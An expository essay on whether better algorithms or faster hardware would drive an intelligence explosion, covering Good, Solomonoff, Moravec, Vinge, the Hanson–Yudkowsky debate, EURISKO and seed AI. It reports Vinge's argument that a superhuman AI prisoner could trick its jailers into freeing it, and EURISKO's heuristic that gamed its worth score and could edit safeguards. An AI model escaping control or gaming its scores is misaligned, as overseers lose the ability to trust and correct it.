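# Better algorithms and faster hardware in the argument for an intelligence explosion

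## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. An AI system can improve by running on faster machines or by using better methods. Since the 1990s some writers have argued that an explosion driven by better methods would differ in kind from one driven by faster machines alone, and have compared its likely effect on the pace of change with that of the origin of life and the rise of humans.

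The phrase "different in kind" covers several claims, and a reader can accept one and reject another. Separating them requires a few terms and two worked examples.

### Algorithms, hardware and compute

An algorithm is a step-by-step recipe for solving a problem. Princeton University's *Lecture T4*, from an introductory computing course, gives nearly the same definition and adds that the recipe is generally independent of the machine. A child, a clerk and a chip can all follow the algorithm for long multiplication. Hardware speed is the number of steps a machine performs per second. The time a task takes is roughly the number of steps divided by the machine's speed, so an algorithm with fewer steps or a faster machine can shorten it.

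Gains from faster hardware and better algorithms multiply. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, in which a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 43 million times. This is only one problem, and others may have gained far less from better algorithms.

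An AI system is also a program running on a machine, so the same division applies. Its algorithms include its design, its training procedure and the way it works through a question once trained. Its hardware supplies compute, the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI systems. A speed gain means the same computation finishes sooner because the hardware is faster or there is more of it. An algorithmic gain is a better method that gets more from the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. For example, if a new training method reaches last year's test score with a quarter of the calculation, efficiency has quadrupled.

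### The loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂ and AI₂ creates AI₃, and includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build something entirely new. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses "self" in a purely structural sense, not a philosophical one, and also counts better chip designs and manufacturing processes among the results. Recursive self-improvement can therefore proceed through better algorithms, better hardware, or both.

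*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the restriction that the improvement must expand the system's capacity to improve. A chess program that gets better at chess does not thereby get better at writing chess programs. The same paper treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the "singularity" as the end state. Many writers use "singularity" loosely for all three.

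In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that such a loop explodes only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to nine more in all, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements.

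Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on how fast capability grows. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing better AI, faster and better each time, with exponential growth as the result. Strictly, exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a loop whose rounds keep getting quicker and more productive would grow faster than that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes two forms of this faster growth. If the first doubling of capability takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within two years, and the curve goes to infinity on a definite date. If the doublings take twelve months, then six, then four, then three (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), growth is still faster than any exponential, but the total time increases without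 limit, so there is no such date. Some writers use "explosion" only for the infinite case, but most do not. The speed of growth depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor.

### A mind a million times faster

A pure speed gain would be a human mind copied into a computer and run a million times faster, with no change to how it thinks. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the copy would live through a subjective year every 32 seconds. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) already fitted a year into half a minute and a human lifetime into an hour. In a 2014 passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says such a mind could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is correct, since a thousand subjective years would take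 just under nine hours.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports the figure of a million by comparing transistors with neurons. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of ten million or more. Even if it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation, the ratio is still at least ten thousand. This comparison of parts does not establish how fast a whole mind would run, so the million is best treated as an illustrative round number.

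The fast mind cannot speed up anything outside itself. In Bostrom's example, a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would see a teacup take hours to fall. For a mind running at a million times human speed, an eight-hour experiment would last about 900 years, and a chip factory that takes three years to build would take three million years. The fast mind is also a copy that thinks exactly as its original did, so it will not reach any idea that the original could never have reached, given any amount of time. It is hard to say what those ideas are, since people given a thousand years come up with a good deal.

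### Sorting a thousand things, then a million

A slide in the same Princeton lecture compares better machines with better algorithms. A new machine costs a lot, makes "everything" finish sooner and brings quantitative improvements, whereas a new algorithm costs little, may bring "dramatic qualitative improvements" and may determine whether a given problem can be solved at all. This is a brief version of the "different in kind" claim, in teaching material that isn't about an intelligence explosion. The example that follows is sorting.

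Insertion sort and mergesort both put n items in order. Insertion sort works the way many people arrange a hand of cards, taking each card in turn and moving it left past any larger ones. At worst, every card must pass all the cards before it, so the number of steps grows in proportion to n². Mergesort splits the pile in half, uses mergesort again to sort each half, and merges the sorted halves by comparing their top cards. There are log₂ n rounds of merging, because that is how many times n can be halved before reaching 1 (about 10 for a thousand items and 20 for a million). Each round handles all n items, so mergesort takes n log₂ n steps.

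| Items (n) | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Gain from the better method | Gain from a machine 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 | 100 |

The better method and the faster machine give the same speedup on a thousand items, but on a million items the better method's speedup is 500 times as large.

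These counts leave out constant factors, which matter in practice. In a real run on 1,000 items in the Princeton lecture, insertion sort made 256,313 comparisons and mergesort made 9,976. The ratio is about 26 rather than 100, mainly because a card in a shuffled pile travels only about half as far as in the worst case, which reduces insertion sort's comparisons to about n²/4. At that rate, insertion sort would make about 12,500 times as many comparisons as mergesort on a million items. For very small piles, insertion sort can be faster. In an exercise from the textbook chapter *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*, insertion sort takes 8n² steps and mergesort takes 64n log₂ n, so insertion sort takes fewer steps for piles of up to 43 items.

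Constant factors and hardware speed change the input size at which the better algorithm becomes faster, but neither removes that point. Emory University's *What's more important* compares insertion sort on a machine a million times faster with mergesort on the old machine. Which finishes first depends on the size of the input. By the plain step counts, mergesort takes the lead at around 25 million items. According to another lecture from Princeton University, a computer ten times faster tends to have ten times the memory, so its owner gives it ten times as many items, and the n² method then takes ten times as long as it did on the old computer.

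Mergesort's speed advantage over insertion sort grows with the size of the task, but this does not by itself amount to a new ability. Both produce the same list, and anyone willing to wait can get it from insertion sort.

Gains in efficiency also have a limit. Mathematicians have proved that no method that works by comparing items can guarantee a sorted list of n items in fewer than roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n comparisons. For a thousand items that is about 8,500, and mergesort needs just under 10,000. Sorting has already had its one large improvement and has almost no room for another, but a loop of self-improvement needs a long series of large improvements.

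### Three claims inside "different in kind"

The claim most relevant to speed is that AI can improve AI software in a self-contained loop while the stock of hardware stays fixed. This software-only loop still needs the existing chips and the power to run them. But an AI system can try a better algorithm on the machines it already has, whereas a faster chip must first be manufactured. This is why the idea of a "seed AI", a program that rewrites itself, appealed so much to early writers. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that AI will take over the software loop first, and that this loop will have the shortest delays because each new round requires training a new model rather than building a new factory.

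For this to work, software research must keep producing enough progress to sustain itself even as the easy ideas run out. The usual measure is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Progress must also escape a compute bottleneck, which arises because new ideas must be tested in experiments that need compute. This may be difficult, because Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that, historically, the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions.

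The sorting example also shows a second difficulty for the self-contained loop. Mergesort's advantage grows only if the pile grows; if the pile stays at a thousand items, the advantage stays at a factor of 100. Likewise, a scale-dependent algorithmic gain in AI is one that grows with the amount of compute used. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, such gains account for most of the last decade's improvement in the efficiency of pre-training, the long first phase of a language model's training. If that is right, the property that makes better algorithms look so much more powerful than faster machines also makes them depend on a growing supply of machines.

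The claim of new abilities is that a better mind can do things that a faster copy of the old one could not do in any practical time. The time limit is needed because a person with a pencil and unlimited patience could in principle carry out the steps of any program. Sorting does not support the claim very well, since a machine a million times faster lets the n² method sort a thousand times as many items in the same time. Other problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, support it much better. Factoring the numbers first takes about 2ᴺ steps for numbers of N binary digits, according to the Princeton lecture. For 100 digits, that is 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, or 40 million years on a machine a million times faster. Euclid's method needs on the order of 100 divisions. With the factoring method, the faster machine could handle only 20 more digits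 in the same time. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* describes such a change of method as opening up problems "in a way that no amount of hardware improvement can".

New abilities in this sense exist, at least in mathematics. For the claim about minds to hold, some important problems in science or AI research would have to resemble finding the common divisor, where the method in use is hopelessly slow but an easy one exists. A better mind would also have to be able to find the easy method. Intelligence is not a single problem with a known number of steps, so counting steps can't settle whether these conditions hold.

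The remaining claim is that the results of better thinking are harder to foresee than those of faster thinking. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI gives the classic illustration in its account of the views of Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician. To know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. By extension, nobody can say what a mind smarter than any human would do.

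A better algorithm does not by itself make the future unpredictable, since anyone can say exactly what list mergesort will return. The algorithm would have to give different answers, not just the same answers sooner, and the outcome would have to depend on those answers. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move, for example, can still bet sensibly on who will win. The contrast with speed is also weaker than it looks, because a mind that does a thousand years of work by the evening is not predictable in any useful sense, even if all its thoughts are ordinary human ones. The strongest version of the claim, that the future after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable, undermines the rest of the argument, because anyone who holds it cannot consistently forecast that progress will then speed up.

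## 1965 to 1996: an explosion driven by faster machines

Good (1965) made a four-step argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning.

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
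2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion "unquestionably" follows, and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought someone would probably take the first step before 2000, but nobody did. The second step is hard to deny, although a design also has to be built and tested, which takes more than intellect. The third step has a small gap, because Good's machine outdoes any one person, but thousands of researchers working for decades would have built it. A machine somewhat better than the best single engineer might still be less capable than all of its makers together.

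The fourth step has a much bigger gap. Even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements could shrink. If the first adds half of the original ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, no machine ever reaches double the original ability. The improvements could also take longer and longer. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten doublings take more than a thousand years. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough, and Good never states this premise.

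The economist Robin Hanson raised this possibility in November 1996, while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He wrote that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement than less intelligent ones had. He thought people knew far too little to rule this out.

Chess offers some evidence. Princeton CITP, the blog of a technology policy centre at Princeton University, plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s on. Hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially, yet playing strength rose in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating for chess players. How much this weakens Good's argument depends on the scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time at any level, so each extra 100 points multiplies a program's odds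 against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds. There is no agreed scale for the ability to design AI, so it isn't clear what a straight line there would mean.

Good also leaves open what makes the better machine better. His definition fits both a machine that reasons like a clever engineer but a million times faster, and one that works at an engineer's pace but has better ideas, since either would outdo any engineer. His remarks suggest that he leaned towards better thinking. In passages collected on the website organism.earth, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and humans the advantage in imagination. He expected a computer's pulses to come perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do an enormous number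 of things at once. He didn't predict how the later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

None of the four steps uses any of this. Several writers who later quantified the argument used machine speed to fill the gap, presumably because speed was the part they could measure.

### Solomonoff's loop

Ray Solomonoff had worked since the 1950s on getting machines to infer general rules from examples. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lays out a series of milestones, with one for a machine that has human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for and another for a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community. This distinction addresses the gap in Good's third step. Training the first human-level machine would cost a great deal, but copying its memory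 into the next would cost very little, and Solomonoff assumed that the price of hardware would halve every four years. Within about ten years there could be ten thousand copies, roughly enough to match the human community. He expected this doubling of the number of researchers to cut the halving time from four years to two.

He then wrote this as two equations. In them, c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

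dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

By the upper equation, the community grows by however much computing power the money buys. By the lower one, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff sets A to 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years. Combining the two gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the square, doubling the size of a large community makes it grow about four times as fast, and for any positive R its size reaches infinity on a definite date. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. The size then reaches infinity in about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17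 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years. Ten thousand such machines would then cost 100 million dollars in 2025, and spending ten million a year would bring the infinity about 11 years later. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. All of this depends on someone having written the software by then.

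This community keeps growing, but none of its members thinks faster or better than a human computer scientist. One of Solomonoff's milestones is a machine that can usefully work on its own improvement, but his equations have no term for it. In an afterthought, he argues that two experts in the same head are better than two in the same room, because the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail while people have to talk. That would be a gain in the quality of thinking, which his equations also leave out.

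Toby Ord retells the loop more simply in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and themselves run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, then three months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are a million times faster, and about two minutes remain.

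To the researchers, the pace would seem steady. Each doubling of speed would take two years of their subjective time, so a millionfold speedup would take forty years, about one career. This is ordinary hardware progress, except that each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before. It requires no ideas that human engineers couldn't have had.

Yudkowsky gave much the same version in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Hanson (1998) quotes at length in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list. Computing power doubles after two years, again after one more year, and again after another six months. Six months after that, "the computing power goes to infinity". Yudkowsky called this projection fairly pessimistic because it assumes that only the speed of thought improves, not its quality.

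Yudkowsky (1996) had also used the loop to answer Hanson's worry about rising difficulty. He wrote that outrunning a task requires no gain in smartness, however steeply the task's difficulty rises, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles every couple of years. Hanson began his reply, which Lorrey (1996) quotes in a later message, with "Computer power does not equal smartness."

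Another problem with Yudkowsky's reply is that a doubling every two subjective years requires the twentieth doubling to take no more work than the first. Good's argument was missing the same premise about minds that this one needs about chips, so Hanson's question still applies.

### How quickly the machines must speed up

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked out how far one could weaken such assumptions before the infinity disappeared. He begins by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed goes to infinity on a definite date.

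Moravec thought the fixed factor "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and because searching a growing store of knowledge takes computation. So he tried weaker rules. If total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, it still becomes infinite in a finite time, but if it grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

One of Moravec's examples of an addition to knowledge is a faster sorting method, which he counts as halving the computation needed for a result. His equations treat this the same way as a denser circuit that doubles the number of components on a chip, with no difference in kind between software and hardware. This leaves out the feature that made mergesort so impressive, which is that its advantage grows with the number of items to sort.

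He found the boundary a few years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, takes a quantity x whose rate of growth depends on its own size. If the rate is x, growth is exponential. If the rate is x raised to any power above 1, even 1.001, x reaches infinity on a definite date, though a distant one. If the rate is x(1 + log x), x grows far faster than exponentially but does not reach infinity on any date. If the logarithm is squared, x again reaches infinity on a definite date.

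Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design and every later one takes the same amount of thinking. If speed grows in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the successive waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. Their total has no limit, although the first thousand generations fit into about 15 years. If speed grows as the square of the generation number instead, the waits are 2 years, 6 months, about 12 weeks and about 6 weeks, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

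In Ord's account, Moravec's threshold lies just above the rule that makes the nth generation n times as fast as the first. For the generation times to have a finite sum, the nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor of more than n × log n × log(log n), and so on through further nested logarithms. This requires very little improvement from one generation to the next. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the hundred-and-first is only about 2% faster than the hundredth, and the sum is still finite. The requirement that the generation time shrink all the way to zero is harder to meet.

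### What stops the loop in practice

The obstacle Hanson had in mind is that each doubling takes more work than the last, and its effect depends on how much more. The table starts from the same two-year doubling and changes one assumption at a time.

| What each doubling needs | Ten doublings (1,000 times faster) | Twenty doublings (a million times faster) |
|---|---|---|
| The same work every time | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
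| 1.5 times the work of the last one | about 7.5 years | about 8 years |
| Twice the work of the last one | 20 years | 40 years |
| Three times the work of the last one | about 227 years | about 13,300 years |
| The same work, plus three months in the factory | about 6.5 years | about 9 years |

If each doubling in speed takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, speed still reaches infinity, but after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. Above that, each doubling takes longer than the last. Needing twice the work is therefore the same threshold as r = 1 in software research.

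Hanson's 1998 objections bear on which row is right. He argued that over the previous half century, hardware's doubling time had not changed in proportion to the number of hardware researchers, and he did not expect twice as many researchers to double the pace. He had no figures and asked the list for some. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the late 1990s, says the doubling time had shortened from two years to eighteen months, a small change.

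If the number of researchers grew a good deal and the pace barely changed, each doubling was taking more work than the last. Ord agrees that Moore's law has needed more and more labour, partly because researchers find the easy ideas first and partly because they duplicate each other's work. But this shows only that the factor is above 1. For it to reach 2, the effective research effort would have had to double with every doubling of hardware, and Hanson didn't suggest anything that extreme. His evidence is also about adding researchers rather than speeding them up. Speeding up a researcher adds no colleagues to coordinate with, so the objection applies more strongly to Solomonoff's growing group of researchers than to Yudkowsky's loop.

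Factories are a harder obstacle to overcome, because faster thinking does not speed them up. The last row of the table assumes that each generation spends only three months in production, far less than in the real chip industry. Speed then no longer reaches infinity. It settles into doubling about four times a year, which is still sixteenfold annual growth.

Ord points out that each generation of chips has also needed more capital than the one before. Solomonoff's equations hold spending constant and let each dollar buy more computing power. If development costs keep rising, someone has to raise the money, and lenders and customers still make decisions at ordinary human speed.

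There are also physical limits. Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means that the equations have broken down. He wrote that computing had become cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He foresaw several more, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". Leitl (1996), replying on the mailing list, thought hardware was already levelling off and would soon hit the limits of the process that prints circuits onto silicon, but this prediction was decades too early.

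A distant limit does not refute the more modest claims. Solomonoff predicted a hundredfold increase, which takes fewer than seven doublings, and the loop can produce those without approaching infinity.

Yudkowsky (1998) conceded most of this the same day Hanson pressed him, replying that the loop illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He granted that nothing justified endless doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He defended the loop as a "least-case argument", a lower bound on what would really happen, because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. This defense is weak because a least case should rest on assumptions that nearly everyone grants, and hardware that doubles forever at constant effort is not one of them.

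In the same message he emphasized software instead. He believed he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought it might take ten years with a substantial fraction of the existing Internet and weaker hardware. On this view nobody needs to wait for faster chips, though the only evidence he offered was his own confidence.

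### The fast dog

Vernor Vinge had already argued that speed was the less important part. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge based the forecast largely on the trend in hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good, he argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence.

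Vinge then distinguishes weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which is something more than "cranking up the clock speed". He makes the distinction in passing while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, come up with helpful advice that happened to set him free. So Vinge does not think weak superhumanity is harmless, but he expects such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after living through tens of thousands of years of its own.

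To show that the strong kind is different, he asks whether a dog's mind, if sped up enormously, could reach a human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living."

Almost everyone will answer no, and if that is right, at least one kind of mind lacks something that extra time does not supply. A fast dog also can't design computers, so speeding it up would not start the speed loop. In both Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's accounts, the loop can begin only once machines have human ability.

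Vinge asserts that a possible mind stands above humans as humans stand above dogs, but his dog example does not show this. He admits that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, and adds only that the difference "appears to be profound". One reason to doubt the parallel is that people have language and writing, so they can correct each other and build on the work of earlier generations. Unlike a dog, a person can also follow a written method that he could never have invented. Humans may have passed a threshold of ability above which a mind can achieve almost anything, given enough time.

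But following a method is much easier than finding it, and a person who can hold only a few ideas in mind at once may never see a connection among fifty, however long he lives. The dog example can't settle whether speed could make up for this limit, because we judge it as the more intelligent species and have never been able to compare ourselves with a mind smarter than ours. David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later examined the distinction between faster and better thinking more carefully.

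Vinge adds in an aside that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and *then* ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". This is the most useful part of the passage because it introduces the algorithmic gain. The speed is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the wiring. Vinge doesn't say who does the rewiring or how hard it is. In his example it has to be someone cleverer than the dog, while an intelligence explosion needs minds that can improve on their own design. The version he published in *Whole Earth Review* the same year, *Technological Singularity*, omits the aside.

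Strong superhumanity is also why Vinge calls the outcome unpredictable. He describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", because greater-than-human intelligence would then be driving events. Without such intelligence, he thought, fast technical progress would bring only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. As evidence, he cites science fiction writers who tried to predict in detail how technology would develop. They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but by the 1980s they saw "an opaque wall across the future" getting close.

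This is weak evidence, because a novelist's failure to invent a convincing superhuman character shows a limit of fiction, and a forecaster often needs much less detail than a character requires. Vinge himself makes several forecasts about what lies beyond the wall. He expects minds there to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

Speed is also part of Vinge's explanation for the wall beyond which the future is hard to predict. He expects that developments people once thought were a million years away will arrive within a century. His comparison between humans and animals is partly about speed too. He says humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads.

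Solomonoff had predicted the same kind of shock from a larger research community alone. If the community were a hundred times larger, he wrote, people might face relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers and digital computers all in a single year. Yet he expected the machines to make the future easier to foresee, because they would have better models and more computing power to predict the results of social action. He accepted that some limits would remain, such as people changing what they do once they hear a prediction. The two views are compatible because Vinge was writing about what people can foresee now, while Solomonoff was writing about what they could foresee later with the machines' help.

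## 1976 to 2008: programs that rewrite themselves

A program that improves its own code avoids a persistent obstacle in the hardware loop, the wait for a chip factory. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) says computer scientists have dreamed of such software since the field began. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, got a program to do a little of this around 1980. Later designs were far more ambitious, but nobody had built one in full by 2008.

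### EURISKO

Lenat's first discovery program, AM, appeared in 1976 and looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. Each concept was a few lines of code in the programming language Lisp. AM altered or combined these lines to get new concepts, and used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try. It rediscovered arithmetic but then stopped finding interesting concepts. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

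Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, which suited the simple concepts it started from. AM had no way to find new ones for the fields it moved into. So he built a second program, EURISKO, that treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that everything in the program is a "unit", whether it stands for a number, a weapon in a war game or a heuristic. A unit is a list of labelled slots. One slot holds a score for the unit's worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rises or falls with the unit's record. Because heuristics are also units, a heuristic can alter other heuristics or itself.

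In one round of this loop, a heuristic called H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic was to generalise anything with a good record, so EURISKO made a variant of H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The variant passed its first test of relevance much more often, but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of taking effect and recorded how well it did. One of the rules that survived was never to change an AND to an OR in a heuristic's conditions. This gain is tiny, but a self-improvement loop needs gains of this kind, because they make the next attempt at improvement slightly better.

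The loop took years to get working. At first a heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", some more than a page long. Almost any change to these blocks produced rubbish. Lenat gradually split them into dozens of small slots, each with a narrow purpose. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same crude changes began to produce good heuristics. So the largest advance in EURISKO's ability to improve itself came mostly from Lenat, who found a better way to write heuristics.

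EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered the rules as 146 units, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated was best. After each simulated battle, EURISKO generated rules that might explain why the winner had won, checked them against earlier battles, and used those that held up to design the next fleet. It ended up with 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In the first exchange of a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and the enemy lost 5 of its 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

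This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet that was very fast and had no armour. A heuristic from the first year, which favoured nearly extreme designs, helped produce the second fleet. Its reuse is the best evidence that EURISKO had found something more general than one good fleet.

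But EURISKO won with Lenat's help. It used about 1,300 hours of computer time, and every morning Lenat went through the night's work, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. EURISKO also did best at finding loopholes. In Traveller, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough.

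*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a discussion forum post, raises the suspicion that the win owed more to the game than to EURISKO. Perhaps anyone who simulated enough battles would have found a winning fleet, in which case an ordinary search program could have done the same without altering its own heuristics. Lenat had some contrary evidence from another experiment, which simulated animals evolving. Random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics that EURISKO had found made rapid progress. This shows the value of learned heuristics, but not of a long chain of improvements.

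In mathematics, EURISKO started with fifty heuristics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200 as interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new types of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to mathematics. The argument for an explosion depends on how many good heuristics the next 500 hours would have yielded, but Lenat's paper doesn't make that comparison.

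EURISKO also had some access to its own code, including descriptions of about half of its functions. It tried replacing one equality test with a quicker, stricter one wherever the slower test appeared. Most of the replacements caused bugs, but a few were improvements. Lenat had hoped it would also rewrite the code that controlled the whole program, but this "always resulted in bugs". He compared large programs to structures in an unstable balance, where almost any random change breaks something.

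Two of EURISKO's new heuristics went wrong in stranger ways. One soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, he had to add a small layer of code that they couldn't change. The other heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. It was among the first that EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem. The self-crediting heuristic had improved by the only standard the program applied, its score, and a self-improving program can only improve what its tests measure.

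The 1983 paper on EURISKO ends with plans for designing chips and doesn't describe the stall that later writers report. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, explained why programs like EURISKO do not keep going until they become generally intelligent. People learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so those who know little learn slowly, and EURISKO knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. In 1984 he had begun Cyc, a project to enter tens of millions of everyday facts by hand. He expected Cyc to learn mostly on its own after about ten years, and jokingly set the date at September 1, 1994, but it had not made that switch by then.

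Lenat's diagnosis could still be right, since Cyc may have been a poor way to supply the missing knowledge. But one reader of a later account by Eliezer Yudkowsky had understood that EURISKO never stalled, and that Lenat had grown bored of supervising it. Neither of Lenat's papers plots EURISKO's output over time, so it's hard to tell whether it stalled or Lenat lost interest.

### Seed AI

According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Such a program might begin with very little intelligence and reach human ability or more after many rounds of rewriting. He developed the idea in a long web document in 2001 and in a paper that he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007 in the collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. The collection's preface includes "a reasonable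 degree of self-understanding" in its loose definition of artificial general intelligence.

For Yudkowsky, self-understanding meant that a seed AI would know what each part of itself is for and how it contributes to the rest, in addition to having access to its code. EURISKO had records of which heuristics scored well, but no account of why they worked. Similarly, a program that treats the part of itself that stores and retrieves memories as a block of text can only try changes and see what happens. If it also has a model of what memory does for its planning, it can work out what would make its memory better and which other parts a change would harm. Yudkowsky thought that an AI without such knowledge would probably depend mostly on human programmers to improve it.

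He also suggested giving the AI a built-in sense for code, much as people have a built-in sense for shapes and distances. Human programmers have to laboriously work out what code does, and he thought a mind that perceived the code's structure directly might find programming far easier. But he thought a seed AI would gain little from rewriting itself until it was already fairly intelligent, so people would still have to solve the problem of building an intelligent program.

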